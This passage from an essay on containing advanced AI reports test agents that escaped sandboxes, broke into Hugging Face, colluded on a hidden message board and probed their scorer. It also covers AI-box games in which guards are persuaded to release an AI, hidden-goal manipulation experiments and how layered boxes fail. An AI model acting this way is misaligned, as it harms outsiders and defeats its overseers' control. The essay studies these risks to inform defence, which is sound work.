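Competition can favour tighter boxes when they protect the AI's owner. A bank won't buy an agent that leaks its customers' records, and developers who fear for their own files have a reason to install a sandbox like the one in *Sandlock*. But owners have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to everybody else, and if a superintelligence escaped, most of the damage would fall on people who had no say in how tight its box was. Turchin adds that a box stops the contained AI from gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals, so effective boxing favours projects that care less about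 safety.

### Settling for a few answers

A defender of strict containment can reply that a box doesn't have to compete with agents that write code all day. If a superintelligence gave only a hundred answers but one was a cure for cancer, the box would have been worth building. Turchin similarly thinks that the great problems, such as ageing, may need only a finite number of answers from an oracle.

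The reply works best for answers that are hard to find and easy to check, as in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the oracle, provided the checking program has no bug that the oracle could exploit. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* treats reliable mathematical oracles as a step towards safe oracles in general. Turchin calls a very well-isolated AI "rather useless" because it could solve only abstract mathematical problems. That seems too harsh, since some of those problems matter a great deal, but few people would give up everything else AI could do for proofs.

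Armstrong and O'Rourke try to extend the idea to predictions. They begin with an oracle that its operators always switch off before anyone reads its answer. This oracle has no incentive to manipulate anybody, but also none to give a useful answer. Their counterfactual oracle adds an incentive for accuracy. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, people read the answer, but only after switching the oracle off with a reward of zero. The oracle can't tell in advance which case it is in. Since it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by writing one that manipulates a reader.

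As a result, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A public forecast influenced investors, so the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones.

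The design accepts that inaccuracy in exchange for safety. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have forecast 10.5 for the same company, because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would have been perfectly accurate, but announcing it would have raised the company's profit by three quarters.

A counterfactual oracle can answer some valuable questions safely while contained, at least if it pursues only its reward and cannot tamper with the grading. But it can only handle questions whose answers a machine can grade later. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody reads the oracle's answer. The design is also poorly suited to open-ended requests for something new, such as a drug or an engine, because the grading system would need a way to judge whatever the oracle invented.

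When an oracle proposes a new drug, people often can't check whether it is safe without making it, and by then they have already done what the oracle asked. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose studying this problem with a game. A chess player receives advice from an oracle without knowing whether it wants the player to win or lose. The odds of a hostile oracle are high enough that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it. The question is whether the player can do better still by following some of it. A player could safely accept a move whose point is obvious once mentioned, such as an overlooked checkmate. As the oracle gets stronger, though, more of its best moves will be ones the player can't evaluate and so can't distinguish from traps.

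Even a hundred excellent answers from a boxed AI would not control the unboxed systems that other people build, unless one of the answers offered a way to do so. Holden Karnofsky suggested that the first team to build an oracle that acts as a mere calculator could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI. Such an answer would be a long plan with enormous consequences, which a strict box is meant to block. Stephen Omohundro more modestly proposed using tightly constrained systems to develop methods of formal verification and to help design more capable systems that are still safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who describe both ideas, regard oracles as a stepping stone towards safe systems that act freely. On that plan, a strict box is worth the loss of usefulness, but only until people have something better.

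### Making everyone pay

Another reply is that governments could require every developer to use a strict box. No company would then fall behind by using one, because its competitors would have to use one too. This answers the commercial objection well, but only where the law applies. Turchin doubts that anyone would build an elaborate containment system during an arms race, but thinks one could be useful if AI were developed by a single international project, like CERN in particle physics.

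A shared rule would be difficult to enforce. Sotala and Yampolskiy report James Hughes's argument that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries, and that with AGI no clear line separates safe research from dangerous research. Hughes was discussing a ban, but a containment law that removed most of a system's value would also tempt developers to move abroad. The temptation to abandon containment would be strongest in an emergency. James Miller points out that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free a dangerous AI for even a small chance of survival. A government losing a war would therefore be an unreliable enforcer of its own containment law.

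Gwern Branwen argued that progress in computer chips depends on a small number of expensive factories, which are easy to regulate and which nobody could build in secret. An authority that controlled the supply of chips would have a good idea of who could run very large systems. It would still have to inspect how their owners used them, and inspectors may struggle to tell a box that lets one bit through from one that lets through a thousand.

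Regulation also doesn't reduce the loss of usefulness. It makes everybody bear the loss equally, but patients would still go without drugs that a freer system might have designed. Under a law that allowed only a few yes-or-no answers, society would give up nearly as much as it would by halting development, and the dangerous systems would still exist inside their boxes. A milder law that required medium containment would be easier to pass and enforce, but the systems would keep the channels that make them useful, and those channels carry the risk of escape.

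## Why escape routes cannot all be listed in advance

Any box that lets something useful through has at least one opening by design. The case against containment also assumes that the box has openings its operators don't know about, and that a more capable system will find more of them.

The keepers have to close every route because the system needs only one to escape. Suppose a box has 100 routes, and each has a 99 percent chance of being closed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. More careful checking would lower that risk, but only from routes the keepers have listed.

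The locked room described at the start has four broad types of escape route: software flaws, unintended physical signals, setup mistakes, and permitted answers that do harm later. An air gap (no connection to any network) closes many routes at once, but Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that it doesn't protect the test records or stop the system from tampering with the hardware.

### Three kinds of unforeseen route

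What engineers can do about a route depends mostly on how much they know about it.

Some escape routes are well known but left open by mistake. For example, a team may know that a network connection is dangerous but leave one plugged in after a repair. Checklists, a second inspector and software that won't start when the setup differs from the plan can make such mistakes very rare. Closing these routes helps however intelligent the system is, because even a superintelligence can't use a connection that has been removed.

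Other routes depend on a known kind of flaw in an unknown place. For example, programmers know that large programs often mishandle memory, but not which lines of a particular program do so. For their 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. The rate of new discoveries suggested that many more flaws remained.

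Engineers can reduce this risk too, though less completely. They can write less code, choose programming languages that rule out certain errors, and invite outsiders to attack the result. For a small program, they can sometimes prove that it has no errors of a certain kind, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably fix every flaw that is easy enough for a human to find. They saw no reason to think the repaired software would then withstand a system smarter than people, because the remaining flaws would be the ones people find hard to see.

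The last kind of escape route is one that nobody has thought of. The online reference entry *strong uncontainability* illustrates it with a person from the 10th century guessing how people in the 20th century cool their houses. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even a complete blueprint of an air conditioner wouldn't help, because someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

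Lampson's file locks, described earlier, are a more ordinary example. An engineer who thought of a leak as data written somewhere would not have listed the opening and closing of files that a program has permission to read as a possible leak. Once Lampson had described the trick, engineers could look for others like it. But such a discovery protects a box only if its keepers make it before the system does.

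Operators can still block some routes without identifying them. A metal enclosure weakens radio signals however the system produces them, and restricting the system to a single yes-or-no answer limits that answer to one bit of information, however capable the system is. Such general limits are the best reply to the second premise because they don't require a list of forbidden routes. However, each limit covers only one kind of influence, and operators have to know that this kind exists.

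### What a more capable system can find

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry on the reference site Arbital, states the third premise more exactly. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The term describes people's limits, so such an agent might still be unable to leave its box. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play but can be confident that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

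Foresight therefore depends on the setting as well as the system. The Arbital entry *rich domain* calls a setting rich if it has too many possibilities for people to search and its known rules don't firmly limit what could happen. Its examples, in order of increasing richness, run from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, to the human brain and the internet. Tic-tac-toe in the real world ranks above Go as a logical game, because a machine that plays it sits in a room with wiring and people. Every computer, the entry notes, is embedded in the "extremely complicated real world". A strict box is meant to confine the system to a simple setting, such as a choice between two answers, but the computer running it is still in a rich one.

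Another entry, *real is rich*, gives at least a one-third chance that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than reporting which mathematical statements have proofs. That number only makes the phrase "almost all" more precise, and nobody has measured the actual probability.

The third premise is much better supported for known kinds of flaw than for unknown kinds of escape route. More skilled people find more software flaws, and AI agents far short of superintelligence got out of test environments in 2026. For unknown kinds of route, the evidence is mostly an imperfect analogy with history. People in the 20th century had air conditioning because many generations had done experiments and shared the results, not because they had better brains than their ancestors. A system confined to one computer would have to discover new physics with very little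 equipment. It may not need new physics, though, because there are already plenty of routes through software and people.

### The arithmetic of layers

No single barrier is reliable, so most serious designs use several, an approach known as defence in depth. In the container that Babcock and colleagues proposed in 2016, the system must break through the inner layers before it can attack the outer ones. Alarms give the developers a chance to shut the system down after it breaches one layer and before it breaches the next.

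Turchin shows why combining several mediocre barriers is attractive. If each of four independent layers fails one time in ten, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a single flaw defeats every layer at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 99. This removes nearly all of the benefit of the third and fourth layers, and adding more layers doesn't restore it.

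| Layers, each failing 1 time in 10 | Chance that all fail if independent | With a 1 in 100 common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 9 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Keepers who already have four layers would do better to halve the common-cause risk than to add six more.

Nuclear engineers also face this problem, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits how reliable an operator may claim a set of backup systems to be. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), claims about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the protection has to work. ONR considers that the best claim anyone can support for a simple system, and suggests 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 for systems that are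 complex or novel or face a more serious threat. A box for advanced AI would probably belong at the 1 in 1,000 end. Under that limit, an operator could claim a failure rate of about 1 in 900 for Turchin's four layers. The number of demands is also harder to estimate for a contained AI than for a reactor, because the AI decides how often to test its box.

ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, sorts the shared weaknesses into three types. Components may depend on the same supply, such as electricity. They may stand in the same place, where one fire could reach them all. Or they may share a characteristic, such as their working principle. The layers of an AI box could likewise share a processor or a building. They could also share their designers' idea of what counts as a channel, and would then all leave the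 same route open.

Hiring separate teams doesn't solve this. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Out of a million random inputs, 429 made two or more programs fail together, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the instructions that were especially hard or ambiguous.

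The redundancy did help. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and let each trio vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Testing on random inputs also understates the risk from an adversary, who could find one input that causes a failure and use it every time.

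Having AI both build and check the containment system may increase the overlap in blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar models write software, defend it and test it, the same blind spots can survive every stage. It also cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as models grow more capable.

### One adversary facing every layer

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence for general-purpose AI. It gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each fail sometimes but work well together against infectious disease. It adds that such methods are unlikely to suffice on their own because they focus on preventing accidents. Unlike a virus, a contained AI system might study its defences and choose a way around them.

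Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example of how a defence can go wrong by ignoring what an attacker can find out. The attacker can carry out either plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance, but not both. Conventional analysts would expect plan B and spend the whole defence budget on stopping it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). Splitting the budget between the two plans would then save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 from defending only against B.

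A contained system that can study its box before acting has the same advantage. Keepers who say that a layer fails one time in ten may be assuming that the attacker picks a method blindly. Brown and Cox also describe a patient attacker, who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If four layers are each weak one day in ten, independently, they are all weak at once about one day in 10,000. That is reassuring if the system attacks on a random day, but much less so if it can tell when all four layers are weak.

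Layers can fail together even if they share no parts, because they all face the same adversary. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the system is far more capable than its operators believe. If it is, each layer fails 90 percent of the time, and if it isn't, each fails about 6 percent of the time. Averaged over both cases, a layer fails about one time in ten. If the layers failed independently, all four would fail about 1 time in 10,000. But the chance is actually about 1 in 30, because the operators' mistake about the system weakens every layer. Tests of each layer against ordinary attackers would not reveal this shared weakness.

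This is a problem for Turchin's most hopeful calculation, in which about thirty independent measures each fail 90 percent of the time but all fail at once only about 4 percent of the time. Turchin himself writes that an agent with enough ability could get through every stage or find a way around them. Babcock and colleagues identify the system's own outputs as one way around. Outputs reduce the effective depth of the box because a system that gains control through them doesn't have to break the layers one by one. An operator the system can persuade would weaken the box in a similar way.

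Alarms favour the keepers because the system has to avoid every one of them, and a single alarm is enough if the keepers respond in time. This reverses the attacker's usual advantage and makes layered defences valuable against any system that has to learn by trial and error. They help less against a superintelligence that can work out a complete plan before doing anything visible.

Extra guards can also help or hurt, depending on how their managers use them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a larger guard force at a nuclear site is more likely to include someone who is working with terrorists. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that a larger force also lets managers have two people present at every critical task, so that no traitor can act alone. A second AI system could play a similar role in containment, as long as the two systems didn't share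 a flaw or cooperate.

### How far the objections reach

The possibility of an unknown escape route is not enough on its own to reject a safeguard, because any safeguard might fail in a way nobody has imagined. No design improvement can refute the claim that a clever enough system would find a way out. People are still right to lock bank vaults, because vault-makers and thieves are roughly equal in ability, and when a thief invents a new method, the makers can study the theft and improve the next vault.

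The argument from unforeseen escape routes is strong for a superintelligence, because the system would be far more capable than the people who built the box, and its first escape might leave them no chance to build another. The argument is fairly weak for a system that is no cleverer than its keepers and can do only limited damage.

Even for a superintelligence, the argument applies to other safety methods as well as containment. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques and tentatively judged that extreme or sudden growth in capability could defeat at least four of them, including the two most familiar ways of training a model on feedback. Turchin adds that a mathematical proof of an AI's safety may contain a mistake. Unforeseen failures are therefore a reason to distrust containment, but they do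 not by themselves justify ranking it below every other plan. Alignment does have one advantage here, since a system that really had acceptable goals would have much less reason to search for gaps in its safeguards.

Physical limits are a firmer objection, because they apply to every intelligence. The entry on *strong uncontainability* says that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know where they come from. It also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations. If faster-than-light travel were possible, the lack of any sign would be even harder to explain, which is weak evidence that no intelligence can achieve it.

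This objection holds even for a superintelligence, but only if the box's safety follows directly from well-tested physics. Such a box would have to be simple and nearly sealed. Knowing that nothing travels faster than light doesn't help secure a computer with a flaw in its sandbox and a cable to the next room. Physical limits may do more to constrain what a system could achieve after escaping. A critical review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That is a fair challenge to the premise about harm, but it doesn't make the box more secure.

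Defenders of containment can also point to successes in high-security engineering. Turchin notes that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, despite several close calls. Turchin also notes that the worst reactor explosions were about a million times smaller than the several megatons a reactor's uranium could in theory release. At Chernobyl, several of the usual safety layers were missing or switched off, including the concrete containment building, which the reactor never had.

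These cases show that people can manage very dangerous technology for decades, but they are weaker evidence that people could contain a superintelligence. The reactors' record is partly due to physics, since the uranium in most commercial reactors is too dilute for a large nuclear explosion. Reactor operators also don't have to contain something that looks for mistakes in its containment. Guards at weapons sites do face intelligent enemies, but only human ones, so their record supports containing AI systems at or below roughly human level.

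Engineers usually gain confidence in a security system by letting many independent experts try to break it. Babcock and colleagues explain why with Schneier's Law, which holds that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break". If a box only has to hold systems of human ability, the reviewers are as capable as the attacker, so years of failed attacks are good evidence that it works. Human reviewers could not provide the same evidence for a box meant to hold a superintelligence. The entry on *strong uncontainability* leaves open whether reasonable confidence in the best possible sandbox with no rich output channels would be closer to 20 percent or 80 percent.

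## Whether the human guard can be persuaded

Security experts can attack a sandbox for years before anyone relies on it, but a contained system that answers questions also communicates with a person. If a system that produces only text can persuade that person, it can get them to do anything they are able to do, such as copy a file or ask a colleague for a password.

The obvious reply is that the guard can simply refuse. In 2002, Yudkowsky devised a game to test that reply.

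### The AI-box games

In Yudkowsky's game, two people talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays a superhuman AI in a box, and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell that March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

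The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper does it knowingly. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation, but doesn't need a good argument for refusing and may drop out of character.

Some of these rules help the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players must assume it works. The gatekeeper also can't consult friends or destroy the machine before the time is up. Others help the gatekeeper, since a real system could offer real rewards and would have much longer than an evening.

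Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in a July 2002 mailing-list email that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to believe it couldn't happen to them.

He later played three more games against people who offered much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, for a total of three wins in five games. According to LessWrong, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached, and won many but not all of them.

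A player known as Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage's later post, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Two more gatekeepers then paid $300 each to play and agreed to pay another $750 if they lost. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage lost both games, despite having estimated a 90 percent chance of winning the first and an 85 percent chance of winning the second. The first estimate came before a rule change that favoured the gatekeeper. Tuxedage gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, but at least one of those wins was as gatekeeper.

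Few winners have published what they said, but pinkgothic posted the logs, with the gatekeeper's consent, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). The gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 0 percent, but released an AI character that presented itself as friendly and eager to help people. No money was at stake. One reader reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted, commenting that anyone worried about unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper did, but still thought the game showed that somebody would let a real AI out.

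### What the games can show

The games are evidence that even a person who has firmly decided to refuse can be persuaded. Several people who were sure they would win have lost to ordinary humans. Datawitch, who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, couldn't imagine losing to anyone of roughly equal ability but gave in after about four hours. The secrecy weakens this evidence, because outsiders can't rule out that some gatekeepers gave in to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

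The games can't show how often a guard would yield. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five opponents were volunteers, and his stated policy was to play only against advocates of boxing who couldn't imagine being persuaded. Even with five randomly chosen opponents, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Gatekeepers who win also have little to report, and one who read Datawitch's post wondered how many others had never mentioned their wins.

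The stakes also matter, because releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, and a gatekeeper may give in out of curiosity or to make a better story. The gatekeeper won four of the five games described above that had substantial money at stake (three of Yudkowsky's and two of Tuxedage's). Five games are too few to prove anything, but the result fits the idea that people resist harder when they have something to lose. A real guard would have far more to lose, but a real AI could also offer real benefits, such as a working cure for a disease.

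SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, on reflection no longer endorsed the decision. A gatekeeper who released a real system could change their mind too late.

### Experiments on persuasion

Controlled experiments give much better numbers, but they mostly measure how well AI can change people's opinions, which is a different question from whether it can persuade a guard. The largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

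| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the table had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

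Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Getting a guard to break a rule takes much more than changing the guard's opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments, AI models talked to a total of 14,779 UK adults about real petitions. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not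 the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. How much an AI changes people's opinions is therefore a poor guide to what it can persuade them to do.

The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed most among those who didn't. If guards are similar, the greatest risk may come from someone who already partly wants to release the system, perhaps out of pity or because they need its help.

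The experiment closest to a guard's job is in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In it, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI's help, and the AI had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get access to the user's entire home directory. When the AI had a hidden goal, it achieved that goal 65.4 percent of the time across the four scenarios. This raw rate includes people who might have made the same choice anyway.

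Lying doesn't seem to make an AI much less persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI was more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade, whether it argued for correct or wrong answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models allowed to lie could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Later corrections reversed the effect, but that would help a guard only if the correction came before the guard released the AI.

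It is less clear whether a system becomes much more persuasive when it has information about its guard. Wachowiak and colleagues report that Francesco Salvi and colleagues found GPT-4 more persuasive on political topics when it had demographic details about its listener. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit for single political messages. In the experiment with hidden goals, personality profiles made no significant difference. Hiding facts about the guards is still sensible, but these results give little reason to expect it to protect them much.

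None of these participants was a trained guard. They had no rule to uphold and would face no punishment for giving in, and signing a petition takes only a minute. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how easily current AI could persuade a well-chosen guard. But they may understate the danger from a superintelligence, which would be a better persuader than any system tested so far.

### Helping the guard

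One proposal is to have several guards. If all of them must agree to release the system, they work like the layers of a box and, like those layers, might fail together. One argument might work on everybody, or the first guard to give in might start persuading the others. If any one guard can release the system alone, extra guards increase the risk. With three guards who each have an independent 1 in 10 chance of giving in, the risk that at least one does is 27 percent. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI can talk to each member secretly, but left those games to others.

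A related idea is to let the guards read the system's answers but give them no power to release it. The system would then gain nothing by asking a guard to let it out, and Yudkowsky's game would have been impossible to win under its normal rules. But the people who can authorize its release still have to learn about the system somehow. If they rely on the guards' reports, the system can try to persuade them through the guards, and if they read the answers themselves, they become guards who can release it. Someone with no authority might also have enough physical access to let it out. Yudkowsky points out that where security is lax, an AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone.

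Short shifts would limit how long the system can work on one person, and the games offer some evidence that this would help. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage had to leave as soon as the time was up, and Tuxedage suspected that a longer conversation would have ended in a win. Datawitch gave in only after the two-hour minimum had passed. But the conversations about petitions lasted seven minutes on average, so a shift short enough to prevent persuasion might be too short for useful work.

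Frequent rotation also loses the experience guards have gained. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people became less compliant over repeated interactions once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. A guard who has caught the system lying may therefore be safer than a new one, though a capable enough system might never be caught. Written records could pass that experience on, but the next guard would have to read them and take them seriously.

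Warning the guards is easy, but it may not help much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI shopping assistant promoted sponsored products. Even when the products were labeled and shoppers knew that the assistant would promote some of them, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored one, compared with 26.8 percent when the assistant only listed those products first. Shoppers have much less reason to resist than guards do, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how guards would respond.

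Better evidence supports restricting the AI's answer format. The limit on length and speed removed the AI's whole lead over the best human persuaders. But that still left it as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinions by nearly ten points. A format that leaves no room for argument, such as a single yes or no, would be safer but less useful, as described earlier.

The most promising result comes from giving the guard an adviser. In half of their conversations, Wachowiak and colleagues had a second AI read along and privately warn the person when it suspected manipulation. With the adviser, assistants with hidden goals achieved them 30.4 percent of the time instead of 65.4, and their success at getting file access fell by 39 percentage points. The adviser worked even though it was a weaker model than the one it watched. It also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest assistants,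 whose success rate fell by 8.6 points.

A failure rate of 30 percent is still far too high for a dangerous system. A guard with training and a strict rule should do better than a paid volunteer, and the adviser could be combined with a lock that needs several people to open it. These measures could make a box quite secure against an AI that persuades about as well as a talented human. They offer less assurance against a much better persuader, because the adviser and the people who open the lock would all be reading the same AI's words.

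### Influence without release

All of these remedies assume that the system will try to get someone to open the box. It may gain more by staying inside and being useful. Yudkowsky's rules don't cover this, because a gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine loses the game only by voluntarily letting the AI out.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how such influence could grow gradually. As people rely more on AI systems, they leave more decisions to them, and the systems become steadily harder to replace even if they stop obeying. Sotala and Yampolskiy were writing about advanced AI in general, but their argument also applies to a boxed adviser whose recommendations people nearly always follow.

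An electricity company might start by asking a contained system how to run its grid and having engineers compare each plan with their own. After five years of good plans, the company might have stopped training people to make them and built new power lines that no one can balance without the system. The system would still be in its locked room, and every guard would have followed the rules, but resetting the system could cause blackouts.

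This changes when a reset is worthwhile for the operators. Suppose they would lose $10 billion if the system turned against them. If a reset costs $10 million, it is worth doing as soon as they see a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss. If their reliance on the system has raised the cost to $2 billion, it is worth doing only once the chance reaches 1 in 5. They would then tolerate warning signs that would have made them act immediately five years earlier, and nobody would have had to deceive them. The system needn't have planned this either, because ordinary cost-cutting produces the same result.

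Operators can slow the process. They could keep engineers in practice, run the grid without the system for one day a month, or maintain a second system of a different design. Companies already make similar preparations for the failure of an important supplier. These measures keep a reset possible, but they are expensive and look more wasteful the longer the system works well. They also wouldn't reveal a harmful plan hidden in advice that seems good.

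Persuasion and dependence are also problems for oversight, since the people watching an AI system have to judge what it tells them and be willing to switch it off. These problems are therefore weak grounds for ranking containment below oversight.

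## What the 2026 escapes from test environments show

For decades, the case against containment rested on reasoning, analogies and role-playing games. In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders or their computers during security tests. Two of the cases involved escapes. In the third, the agents had permission to use the internet and misused it. None of the systems was superintelligent, and testing is the least demanding use of containment.

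### An unknown flaw in a permitted channel

The most serious case happened at OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its ExploitGym test, an AI agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. However, they could reach an internal service that connected to the internet to fetch software packages for them.

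On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in this service, got online and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that agents had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. In a separate attack, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

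The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the attack.

The agents could discuss them because they had turned the package service into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those that joined recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because it might help the group. A few agents refused.

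OpenAI first thought the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how the flags were obtained. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

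Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their investigation is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of July and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

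OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

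Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July, after another internal alert.

### A connection left open by mistake

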